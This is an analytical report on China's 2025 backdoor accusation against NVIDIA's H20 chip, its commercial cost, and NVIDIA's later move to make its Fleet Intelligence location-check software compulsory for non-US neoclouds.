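### What the public evidence supports

It is well established that the H20 has ordinary security parts. NVIDIA documents them for the Hopper generation and names the H20 as supporting confidential computing, which depends on the other parts. The CAC was therefore right that some of the technology needed to track or disable the chip remotely was mature, but these parts also protect customers and are not by themselves a tracking service or a kill switch.

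There is good evidence that NVIDIA could add location software to an H20 with the owner's cooperation, and reasonable but weaker evidence that it could add some form of lock. Either might fail in an isolated data centre or if the owner refused the update. Chinese buyers' concern about future updates was therefore justified, even if every H20 had no backdoor when NVIDIA sold it.

No public evidence shows that the H20 contained a hidden function, though this lack of evidence would mean more if independent experts had taken the chip apart and published their results. A lock that needed regular permission or ran on a short timer would probably have been noticed. US investigators also hid trackers in servers, which they would have had less need to do if they could already locate NVIDIA's chips. A dormant function activated by a secret command is harder to rule out in any complex closed chip, but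 the Chinese authorities have published nothing that makes one more likely in the H20.

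## What the accusation cost NVIDIA

NVIDIA sold almost no H20s after the summons, but the US licence requirement of April 2025 had already caused its write-down and its largest loss of sales. The accusation can explain only sales that NVIDIA failed to win back from August onwards, and it was one of several obstacles.

### What the US licence rule cost

In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the rule took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). It also took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had committed to buying. The charge reduced its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, from 71.3% to 61.0%. NVIDIA had warned in April of a $5.5 billion charge, according to Fortune (2025).

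NVIDIA forecast that it would lose about $8 billion in H20 revenue the next quarter because of the rule. It confirmed in its quarterly filing that it sold no H20s to customers in China that quarter. It sold about $650 million of the chips to one customer outside China whom US rules did not restrict, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the earlier charge.

The unshipped $2.5 billion and the forecast $8 billion add up to $10.5 billion in lost sales that NVIDIA attributed to the US rule, all before the CAC's summons. The $4.5 billion charge can't be added to that total because it measures what NVIDIA had spent or promised to spend on H20s, while the other two figures measure what customers would have paid, partly for the same chips.

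The table compares sales of these chips with those of NVIDIA's whole data-centre business, using figures from the company's earnings statements, including the ones from November 2025, May 2026 and November 2026.

| Quarter ended | Sales of H20s, then H200s, to China | Main events | All data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6bn | US licence rule; $4.5bn charge | $39.1bn |
| 27 July 2025 | None | US promises licences in mid-July | $41.1bn |
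| 26 October 2025 | About $50m at most | CAC summons; US grants licences; China discourages purchases | $51.2bn |
| 25 January 2026 | None in NVIDIA's forecast | US agrees to H200 sales | $62.3bn |
| 26 April 2026 | None in NVIDIA's forecast | China restricts H200 imports | $75.2bn |
| 26 July 2026 | Under 1% of data-centre revenue | First small H200 shipments | $89bn |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4bn | China still withholds approval for large imports | $107.6bn |

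### Almost no sales after the summons

The CAC summoned NVIDIA on the fourth day of a financial quarter, so the company's quarterly accounts separate the periods before and after the summons almost exactly. In August, the US government granted licences only for certain H20 products and certain Chinese customers.

The price of the licences was the 15% payment to the US government, which President Trump confirmed that month, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. By late August the government had not published a regulation implementing it. NVIDIA warned in its filing that such a demand could expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay. Any payment would have been small, because 15% of $50 million is $7.5 million.

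At first, the Chinese authorities discouraged purchases but did not ban them. Reuters reported on 12 August that officials had called in Tencent, ByteDance and other companies to ask why they needed H20s. The officials also worried that the paperwork NVIDIA requested for the US licence review might contain sensitive information, such as data about the buyers' clients. This security concern was about the licensing process and would have existed even if the chip had no tracking function or kill switch.

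In the second half of August, The Information, a technology news site, reported that NVIDIA had told Samsung, which supplied memory for the H20, and Amkor, which packaged the chip, to stop work on it. Reuters reported a similar request to Foxconn, which assembles servers. NVIDIA said only that it constantly managed its supply chain to address market conditions.

On 27 August Colette Kress, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, and more if customers ordered more. NVIDIA left the chip out of its forecast and ultimately sold about $50 million worth. Kress did not say whether all of that went to China. "Sizable purchase orders never materialized", she said in NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). She attributed this to geopolitical issues and an "increasingly competitive market in China".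 Her explanation did not mention the CAC or backdoors, but "geopolitical issues" could include the actions of both the US and Chinese governments.

NVIDIA did not announce a second write-down on the scale of April's, and its gross margin rose from 72.4% to 73.4%. The April charge had already written off much of the H20 stock, so failing to sell it caused little new accounting loss. NVIDIA had recovered part of that charge through the $650 million sale in the previous quarter, but it lost the chance to recover more.

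### Restrictions on other chips

The next Chinese restriction went further and concerned the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for China. On 17 September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering it. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. According to the newspaper, officials had compared domestic AI chips with the NVIDIA chips that US rules allowed into China and decided that the domestic ones were now as good or better.

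In November, Reuters reported Chinese guidance that data centres built with state money should use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The guidance covered chips from AMD and Intel as well as NVIDIA.

On 8 December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a better chip than the H20, with the government taking 25%. The Commerce Department eased its licensing policy in January 2026. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An import tariff avoids the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports, which lawyers had raised as an objection to the 15% arrangement.

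US approval did not produce many sales either. In February 2026 the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement said NVIDIA had still sold no H200s to China. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although Washington had approved up to 100,000 per company, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). In early November Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

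In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said the H200 chips that did get through were lowering the company's overall gross margin. She did not say why, but the 25% tariff may be part of the reason.

Sales to China reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, the most since April 2025. That was about 2% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, compared with the H20's 12% in the quarter when the US imposed its licence rule. On 17 November, Kress announced that NVIDIA was no longer shipping H200 chips to China. She had become interim chief executive the week before, after Huang resigned. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new management as markedly more cautious about China.

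Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. It came after the scandal surrounding Huang had brought closer scrutiny of NVIDIA's sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026). No public information links the halt to the July 2025 accusation.

### How much of the loss came from the accusation?

Kress estimated that NVIDIA could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the three months after the summons, but it sold about $50 million. The shortfall, a rough measure of what the accusation cost, was about $2 billion to $5 billion, or 3% to 9% of the company's $57 billion in revenue that quarter. Even the high figure is less than half of the $10.5 billion in lost sales that NVIDIA attributed to the US rule. NVIDIA made the estimate while lobbying for access to China, but no better one is public.

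Fortune (2025) reported that Huang called China a $50 billion opportunity for 2025. That figure doesn't measure the cost of the accusation, because it refers to what NVIDIA might earn there with competitive products, including more powerful chips that US rules kept out of China.

The shortfall of $2 billion to $5 billion reflects everything that limited H20 sales that quarter, not only the security accusation. The CAC's summons came after the April write-down and the collapse in sales between April and July, so it could not have caused either, though it could have helped prevent a recovery.

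Beyond that, the dates do little to show what the accusation cost. NVIDIA received its H20 licences only after the CAC had acted on 31 July, so there is no period with licences and without the accusation to compare with August to October. Too much also happened at once to isolate the accusation's effect. Between mid-July and the end of August, Lutnick made his remarks about Chinese dependence, American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm, the CAC summoned NVIDIA, and Trump announced the 15% payment. NVIDIA may even have lost some of the orders before the summons, if the *Financial Times* is right about when the CAC began discouraging purchases.

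Weak demand for the H20 probably explains little. Chinese customers had bought $4.6 billion of the chips in about ten weeks before the April rule, though some may have been stockpiling because they expected tighter US controls. Reuters reported in late July that NVIDIA had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC because Chinese demand was strong. In early September, well after the summons, Reuters found that Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies still wanted the chip. By contrast, Reuters reported that the RTX Pro 6000D was attracting little interest even before news of the CAC's order broke, because buyers thought it expensive for its performance.

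The largest Chinese internet companies apparently remained interested in the H20 after the accusation, and they would have bought more if officials had let them. The lost sales therefore came mainly from government pressure rather than from customers' fear of backdoors, which is important for NVIDIA's argument about trust. Customers with government or national security work may have been more worried about backdoors, but officials also pressed them hardest, so it is hard to separate the two influences.

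Beijing seems unlikely to have blocked the H20 mainly to win trade concessions, because it also restricted imports of the H200, a far better chip that Washington released after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. A government seeking concessions should have welcomed that chip. Chinese officials may have wanted more, such as NVIDIA's newest Blackwell chips, but there is no public evidence that they offered to lift the restrictions in exchange.

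Support for domestic chipmakers explains more of the pattern, because the restrictions spread to products that the CAC had never singled out in public. In the clearest case, the November guidance excluded AMD and Intel chips from state-funded data centres on the same terms as NVIDIA's, so a company could lose those sales without any accusation about its own products. NVIDIA also faced pressure in China that was unrelated to backdoors. It reported in its August filing that Chinese regulators were investigating whether its compliance with US export controls unfairly discriminated against Chinese customers. That case arose from commitments NVIDIA had made when it bought the networking company Mellanox.

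AMD's MI308, an AI chip designed for China, allows a partial comparison. It came under the same US licence requirement and 15% arrangement as the H20, but the CAC did not publicly accuse it of containing a backdoor. AMD reported no MI308 sales to China in the quarter to September 2025, which suggests that NVIDIA might have struggled even without the summons. AMD then sold about $390 million worth in the next quarter. It may have found it easier to return because the CAC had not accused it, but one quarter's sales of a different chip can't establish that. AMD was also a much smaller supplier and may have received its licences at a different time.

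The backdoor accusation probably cost NVIDIA some H20 sales in the summer and autumn of 2025, mostly by giving officials a reason to discourage purchases. How much of the $2 billion to $5 billion shortfall it caused is unknown. It explains much less of what followed, because by November Beijing was restricting foreign AI chips in general. Without the accusation, NVIDIA might have sold H20s for a few more months before those restrictions took effect.

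### Micron and Intel

Chinese bodies had accused two other American chipmakers of security failings in the previous two years. Neither case concerned a location check or shutdown function that US lawmakers wanted to require, so they help show the effect such an accusation can have when no such feature is at issue.

Micron fared much worse than Intel. When the CAC announced the ban in May 2023, it said the company's products had "relatively serious" cybersecurity problems but published no technical details. Micron told investors the next month that customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong brought in about a quarter of its revenue, including sales through distributors, and that about half of this was at risk. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered. Micron would keep selling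 to Chinese carmakers and phone makers, and Reuters reported that mainland China still provided 12% of its revenue in its last financial year.

On 16 October 2024, the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group with close ties to the state, accused Intel of building a backdoor into its products through the Management Engine. It also called for a review of the products, complaining of frequent vulnerabilities and high failure rates. The association could not impose a ban, and the CAC did not announce a review in the months that followed. Intel earned $15.5 billion in China in 2024, or 29% of its revenue, compared with 27% the year before. These figures show how much Intel had to lose, but they are little help in measuring the accusation's effect, because the association made it more than nine months into the year.

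| | Micron | Intel | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the accusation | CAC | An industry association | CAC |
| Date | March to May 2023 | October 2024 | July 2025 |
| Subject | Unspecified security problems | Vulnerabilities, reliability and an alleged backdoor | Tracking and remote shutdown |
| Official outcome | Ban for critical infrastructure | No review announced in the following months | No published finding; officials discouraged purchases |
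| Commercial result | Planned exit from server chips for Chinese data centres | No clear loss in 2024 | About $50m in H20 sales in the first quarter |

Micron's experience shows that a chipmaker can lose an important part of its Chinese business over security claims even when nobody is proposing to put tracking in its chips. The different outcomes for Micron and Intel probably depended more on what the authorities did next than on what the accusers alleged. The CAC followed its complaint against Micron with a formal ban. The association's complaint against Intel made the more alarming claim of a backdoor but led to no public action.

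The availability of substitutes may also have mattered. Chinese companies could buy memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and domestic manufacturers, so banning Micron did China relatively little harm. Intel's processors were harder to replace because so much software runs on them. NVIDIA was in between. Its chips and software were difficult to replace for training large models, but Huawei and others were beginning to offer alternatives to the weakened chips that the US allowed into China.

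These comparisons cannot show how much more NVIDIA would have lost if it had already built a location check into the H20, because it had not announced any governance feature for that chip either.

### Customers outside China

There is no public evidence that any customer outside China cancelled or reduced an order because of the accusation. In the quarter after the summons, NVIDIA's data-centre revenue rose 66% from a year earlier to a record $51.2 billion. Kress said that cloud companies had sold out of capacity and were using all the NVIDIA chips already installed. When she explained the missing H20 orders, she mentioned no market other than China.

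NVIDIA's shares fell in late August after the company reported no H20 revenue from China, according to Fortune (2025). The fall reflects investors' concern about lost sales in China and does not show whether buyers elsewhere distrusted the chips.

NVIDIA's sovereign AI business, which supplies national computing projects mainly through regional cloud companies, more than tripled in the year to July 2026. Foreign governments should be among the customers most sensitive to the idea that Washington could track or disable their chips, so any serious effect of the accusation on sales should have been easiest to see in this business.

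The accusation may have deterred some customers despite NVIDIA's strong sales. NVIDIA could not make enough chips to meet demand, so another buyer would probably have replaced any customer that left, and revenue would have looked the same. Customers also had few good alternatives in 2025, and some may have bought NVIDIA's chips despite doubts. A loss of trust could reduce sales later, when supply is easier or competitors are stronger. It could also affect contract terms in ways that NVIDIA's earnings statements would not reveal, for example if a government asked to inspect firmware before buying.

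## How NVIDIA came to require location checks in 2026

On 30 November 2026, sixteen months after the CAC's summons, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use software that can check where their chips are. A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software, Fleet Intelligence, had started a year earlier as an optional monitoring tool. No law yet required such checks, although Congress was close to passing one.

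### From optional tool to condition of business

Four months after Reber's post against kill switches, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that NVIDIA had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Installation would be optional for customers. Reuters' sources said NVIDIA had been demonstrating the software privately "in recent months", so the company was probably working on it soon after the post appeared, if not before.

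NVIDIA was slow to discuss location in public. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the software would monitor the "health, integrity, and inventory" of a customer's chips, and the site noted that NVIDIA had not formally confirmed that it could locate them. But Wccftech said NVIDIA had confirmed the location technology in a statement. In a blog post that week, NVIDIA called the software an opt-in service that customers install themselves, and promoted it as a way to save power, spot overheating and find failing parts. The post did not mention smuggling or export controls.

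In the same post, NVIDIA made a new denial: "NVIDIA GPUs do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors." This came closer to answering the accusation than the company's press statement on the day of the CAC's summons, which had not mentioned tracking. But it denies only "hardware" tracking, so it does not rule out software on the server that estimates a chip's location.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described the tool as a possible deterrent to smuggling. But smugglers would not install it as long as it was optional, so it could do little more than help honest operators prove where their chips were.

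NVIDIA made the service generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 13 May 2026). It offered the service free to owners, operators and renters of its data-centre chips. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

In November the software stopped being optional for some companies. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published by Tom's Hardware on 6 November, cited Bloomberg in reporting that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. A provider could still refuse, but it would have to give up that status. NVIDIA was also trying to limit who rented the chips. Three days earlier, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) had reported that NVIDIA had told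 its partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies.

On 30 November, NVIDIA extended the requirement from Southeast Asian companies seeking partner status to all neoclouds outside the United States. It now said customers could use Fleet Intelligence to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". NVIDIA did not give a start date, define "neocloud" or say whether the requirement covered chips already in use. As worded, the requirement leaves out American cloud companies with data centres abroad, as well as universities, governments and businesses that buy chips for their own use.

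NVIDIA said the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and was growing. That is a substantial trial but a small share of the chips in use. NVIDIA's own DGX Cloud runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and CNAS's median estimate is that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. NVIDIA did not say how many of the covered chips were outside the United States.

### How the service works

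Fleet Intelligence has two parts, as NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* explains. One is the agent, a small program on each of the operator's servers. The other is the service itself, which NVIDIA hosts. They work together as follows:

1. The operator downloads the agent and installs it with administrator rights.
2. The operator creates an enrolment token, a kind of temporary password, on NVIDIA's website. The agent exchanges it for credentials that let it send data.
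3. The agent reads the state of the server and its chips and sends the readings to NVIDIA.
4. On newer chips, the agent also obtains signed evidence of each chip's identity and firmware, every day or on demand.
5. The service displays the results on a dashboard for the operator.

The readings are mostly technical. NVIDIA (2026) lists each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory, workload and errors, along with the server's processor, disk and network activity. The agent can also read the machine's identification numbers and network interfaces, according to NVIDIA's manual for it, *Usage*. Heavy use over several weeks might suggest that a customer is training a large model, but it would not identify the customer.

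#### Identity

Fleet Intelligence checks a chip's identity by attestation. The agent sends the chip's signed evidence to a separate NVIDIA server, which returns a pass or a fail. A pass does not by itself show where the chip is.

This check has a large gap because Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips but can attest only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* gives the same limit. The Hopper generation includes the H20, as well as the H100 and H200, the chips in some of the American smuggling cases. For Hopper chips, the service relies on unsigned reports from the agent. Anyone can modify the agent's code, so a dishonest operator could in principle send invented readings for a chip that had left the building.

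#### Location

Most public information about the location method comes from Reuters' sources. According to summaries of their account in Tom's Hardware and The Decoder, the software measures delays in communication with NVIDIA's servers and does not use GPS. It is about as accurate as other internet-based location services, which can usually identify a country. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also says the method combines delays with data from the servers.

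NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a much simpler system, in which operators can assign their machines to "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. These labels are useful for managing equipment, but they don't give an export inspector evidence of a machine's location because the operator chooses them. The guide does not explain how the service would check a label.

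How well the check works depends on what NVIDIA times. Suppose a company moves a Blackwell server from Malaysia to Shenzhen and leaves a small computer behind to relay the server's messages. NVIDIA would still see a Malaysian internet address, and if NVIDIA timed only its connection to the relay, the delay would look normal too. But if it timed a reply signed by the chip, the trip from the relay to Shenzhen and back would add roughly 26 milliseconds by fibre. The extra delay would not prove that the chip was in China, but it would give NVIDIA a reason to send someone to look.

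#### Who sees the data

Operators see the readings on their dashboard and can download an inventory report as a spreadsheet. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the operator changes the setting. NVIDIA receives the data because it runs the service. It also collects what it calls anonymous fault signals from all users' machines to help predict failures.

NVIDIA's phrase about BIS audits suggests that operators would show the results to inspectors. Its announcement did not mention giving BIS a direct connection. But an American company holds the records, so US authorities could try to obtain them by legal order without the operator's consent.

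NVIDIA has published the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse it. Operators can also save a sample of the output to see what the agent collects. They cannot inspect the service on NVIDIA's side in the same way, and any location estimate would presumably be made there. The agent's code also does not show what is in the chip's closed firmware, the subject of the original Chinese accusation.

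#### What happens if an operator refuses

An operator can leave the service with a single command, "unenroll", which deletes the agent's credentials and stops it from sending data to NVIDIA. The chips keep working afterward. According to NVIDIA, the agent only reads information and cannot change how a GPU is set up or runs.

Any penalty would therefore be commercial. NVIDIA did not name one when it announced the requirement, but it could withhold partner status or decline to supply more chips. It could also inspect sites where machines had stopped reporting, since it said it would continue to visit customers' sites to check that products were where they should be.

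### The pressure behind the change

Smuggling cases had accumulated since the software first appeared. In December 2025, Parameter noted that federal prosecutors had uncovered smuggling operations worth more than $160 million. A Super Micro co-founder was indicted in March 2026. These cases made it harder for NVIDIA to argue, as it still did in October, that diversion was too small to need a technical remedy.

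BIS added to the pressure with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies in countries barred from buying those chips, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Martin (2026) adds in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high.

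A week after the rule came into force, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) described a report that NVIDIA had halted shipments to the region and that Dell, Super Micro and other server makers had been told to suspend theirs. Neoclouds there now had to convince American officials that they could be trusted with chips. Fleet Intelligence might help by showing that the chips had not moved, but it would not show whether a Chinese company was renting them, which is the new rule's main concern.

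The third source of pressure was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation over the alleged smuggling of NVIDIA chips into China. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts Megaspeed's contracts at $13.3 billion, citing documents. Congress was investigating NVIDIA's sales to the company and Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Huang resigned over the affair in November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, about a week before NVIDIA announced the location requirement. The board had also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

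NVIDIA made the announcement just before Huang was due to testify (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). On 1 December, members of the House questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies like NVIDIA could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

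Huang told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he also said NVIDIA had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. His tone was clearly different from that of the company's October statement about "insignificant diversion", but the two statements are compatible because Huang's admission did not include the number of chips smuggled.

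His opening statement, published in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), also relied on the claim that NVIDIA had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them. Location checks support that defence by giving NVIDIA evidence that it is trying to prevent smuggling, but they also give it information that it could later be blamed for ignoring. An exporter's liability depends largely on what it knew, and a company that receives daily reports from its customers' servers will find it harder to claim it didn't know of a problem if 500 of them stop reporting.

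Bloomberg reported the partner condition before Huang resigned and before the BIS rule took effect, so neither event can have started the change, although NVIDIA may have known that the rule was coming. NVIDIA extended the requirement to every non-US neocloud after both events, one day before the House hearing. That timing makes political pressure a likely reason for the extension, or at least for announcing it then. NVIDIA said only that it wanted to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion".

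### Does the requirement contradict the August 2025 post?

Reber's post rejected hidden or hard-wired controls and accepted software that users knew about and controlled. The table compares that position with Fleet Intelligence when it was optional and after NVIDIA required it for some customers.

| | Position in August 2025 | Optional software, December 2025 | Requirement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
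| Consent | Software features are acceptable if they are optional and the user controls them | The operator decides whether to install it | Non-US neoclouds must use it |
| Removability | Objects to controls that owners cannot remove | The operator can leave at any time | The operator can still leave, but would break NVIDIA's requirement |
| Hidden access | Never acceptable | NVIDIA discloses the monitoring and says little about location | NVIDIA discloses the location check but has not published its method |
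| Power to disable | Never acceptable | None; the agent only reads data | None; NVIDIA could refuse to sell more chips |

NVIDIA has kept to its position on hidden access and the power to disable chips. Operators install the agent themselves and can read its code, and it has no function for stopping a chip. On the available evidence, Fleet Intelligence is neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The requirement does not contradict the December 2025 denial, which concerned hardware, because software on the server does the tracking.

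NVIDIA's position has changed on consent. Reber accepted monitoring software because it was optional. A neocloud in Singapore that must run Fleet Intelligence to remain a customer has little control in practice, even though it can still type the command to leave. NVIDIA could reply that customers agree to the software when they agree to buy the chips. That is legal consent, but it is weaker than "optional" implied, particularly when the seller has over 90% of the market.

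Reber never promised that NVIDIA would not make software a condition of sale, so the company has not broken an explicit commitment. But his distinction was persuasive because any monitoring was the buyer's choice. NVIDIA could give nervous buyers that assurance in August 2025, but it can no longer give it to neoclouds outside the United States.

Some of the security objections NVIDIA and its allies raised against government plans also apply to NVIDIA's own service. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy had warned that chip location records could be valuable to attackers, and a service covering 100,000 GPUs will hold many of them. The agent is also a target because it runs with administrator rights on every enrolled server. It is harmless as long as it only reads data, but an attacker who put malicious code into an update might gain access to all those servers. Publishing the code reduces this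 risk if operators check each new version before installing it.

These risks are still much smaller than those of a kill switch, because operators can remove the agent and their chips do not depend on the service. NVIDIA has shown that a location check can run without the remote shutdown function that Reber criticized, but not yet that it can catch a determined smuggler.

### Early reactions

The requirement is only days old, so there is little evidence of what it has cost NVIDIA. The company's latest accounts end on 25 October, before even the partner condition became public.

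International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells NVIDIA systems and has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia, is one of the few businesses to have commented on record. Richard Rudometkin, its vice president of global sales, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" and risked "vilifying an entire region". He said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced further compliance requirements, and that he did not yet know whether business would slow down.

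He complained mainly about the BIS licensing rule. He was much more positive about Fleet Intelligence, saying that if promising to use it would help his customers get approval for chips, "by all means, we're going to do it". This is one reseller's opinion, and his company has an interest in staying on good terms with NVIDIA. But it fits the argument by supporters of the Chip Security Act that customers will accept location checks in return for easier access to chips. Neither NVIDIA nor BIS has promised that using the software will help customers get approval.

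NVIDIA's announcement of the general release quoted Lambda's chief scientific officer praising the service's alerts and reports. He was talking about maintenance, and Lambda is an American company that adopted the software when it was optional. His praise shows that the tool is useful to operators, but not how a foreign company feels about having to use it.

The requirement's effect on sales will also be hard to measure, because NVIDIA introduced it in the same month as the BIS rule, the reported halt in shipments to Southeast Asia, the end of H200 shipments to China and the change of chief executive. If orders from the region fall in the coming quarter, the licensing rule will be a more obvious cause than free monitoring software.

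Chinese regulators now have firmer grounds for objecting than they had in July 2025, when the CAC summoned NVIDIA over tracking features that American politicians had only proposed. NVIDIA has since built location software, made it compulsory for a group of foreign customers and linked it to audits by a US government agency. Read literally, the term "non-US" includes neoclouds in China, whose servers would have to send data to an American company. The CAC could object to that under the same data laws it cited in 2025, which apply more clearly to a service that collects data than to the sale of a chip.

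NVIDIA has less to lose in China than it did when the CAC first acted, because its sales there are now small and it has stopped shipping the H200. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad may matter more. If they stopped using data centres that run Fleet Intelligence, neoclouds in Southeast Asia would lose customers and might buy fewer chips. But the BIS rule and NVIDIA's reported 49% cap are already pushing those customers out, whether or not they object to the software.

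## Whether chipmakers pay for adding such features before the law requires them

NVIDIA announced its location requirement too recently for sales figures to show what it cost. A chipmaker deciding whether to add a governance feature before the law requires it can therefore learn mainly from the H20 episode, which supports two opposite lessons.

### The case for waiting and the case against it

The more familiar lesson is that no chipmaker should add such features before the law requires them. American lawmakers had only proposed location checks when the CAC summoned NVIDIA, so shipping chips with them would presumably hurt a company far more. CSIS reasons this way, calling the H20 controversy an early example of the backlash that "embedded security features" can provoke. That wording assumes the H20 had such a feature, which nobody has shown. The link between the controversy and the proposals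 has better support. Geopolitechs considered the proposals the CAC's key reason for getting involved, and expected that private Chinese companies might hesitate to buy the chip.

The case for waiting depends on three assumptions. The first is that the American proposals caused the accusation, rather than just giving Chinese officials a convenient argument for favouring domestic chips. The second is that China reacts more strongly when a company ships a feature than when it only talks about one. The third is that buyers who distrust the feature have another supplier, because otherwise they will complain and keep buying.

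Waiting did not protect NVIDIA, however. The company had acknowledged no tracking or shutdown function, and CPO Magazine noted that no public evidence supported China's accusations, but officials still discouraged purchases. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that NVIDIA could lose more of the Chinese market because of the CAC's scrutiny, according to PC Gamer. Micron and Intel also faced security accusations when nobody was proposing to track their chips.

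The H20 episode justifies adding such features before the law requires them only if a real feature would add little to the suspicion that already exists. The episode cannot show this, because NVIDIA might have fared much worse if the CAC had been able to point to a working location check in the chip.

Supporters of location checks favour moving early because the checks could open markets. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, has said that tracking requirements could make American chip companies "less competitive". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the opposite is true, because checks would let companies sell more to trusted partners. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly expects many buyers in restricted countries to want a way to prove they are complying with their licences. An analyst quoted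 by Vietnam Star saw the same use for NVIDIA's optional software. Baker and colleagues think American companies could earn more if governments verified how customers use exported chips instead of banning sales to whole countries, though a location check cannot show what a chip is doing. All of these gains depend on Washington relaxing its restrictions in return, which it has not promised to do.

The closest thing to a test came after NVIDIA's location software became public in December 2025. If offering such a feature harms a chipmaker far more than facing proposals for one, NVIDIA's position in China should have worsened. Instead, China later authorised large purchases of the H200, and NVIDIA's Chinese sales in the quarter to October 2026 were its highest in 18 months. This is weak evidence about a compulsory feature, because the H200 is a much better chip than the H20 and Chinese buyers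 could choose not to install the software. But it suggests that a company can offer an optional location tool without losing the Chinese market entirely.

### When moving early pays

A simple model shows why both lessons can be right for different markets. Moving early pays if

A chipmaker gains financially from adding features such as kill switches before the law requires them if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. The benefit is the fall in the chance of a sales ban multiplied by the sales the ban would stop. The cost is the rise in the chance of losing wary buyers multiplied by their purchases, plus the cost of engineering.

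The numbers below are invented for illustration. "Wary buyers" are customers who suspect that a location check serves the US government. In both cases, the company expects the check to reduce the chance of a US ban on $10 billion of annual sales from 40% to 30%.

| | Market already closing | Open market with wary buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that a ban would stop | $10bn | $10bn |
| Fall in the chance of a ban | 10 points | 10 points |
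| **Expected gain** | **$1bn** | **$1bn** |
| Wary buyers' purchases | $2bn | $10bn |
| Chance of losing them without the check | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of losing them with the check | 90% | 40% |
| **Expected loss of sales** | **$0.2bn** | **$3bn** |
| Engineering cost | $0.02bn | $0.02bn |
| **Result of moving early** | **$0.78bn better** | **$2.02bn worse** |

In the closing market, the company will probably lose its wary buyers whether or not it adds the check, so adding it risks little. Adding it early is worthwhile there if doing so lowers the chance of a ban by more than 2.2 percentage points, compared with 30.2 points in the open market. An exact calculation would count profit instead of sales, but at a 70% margin the check would still be profitable only in the closing market.

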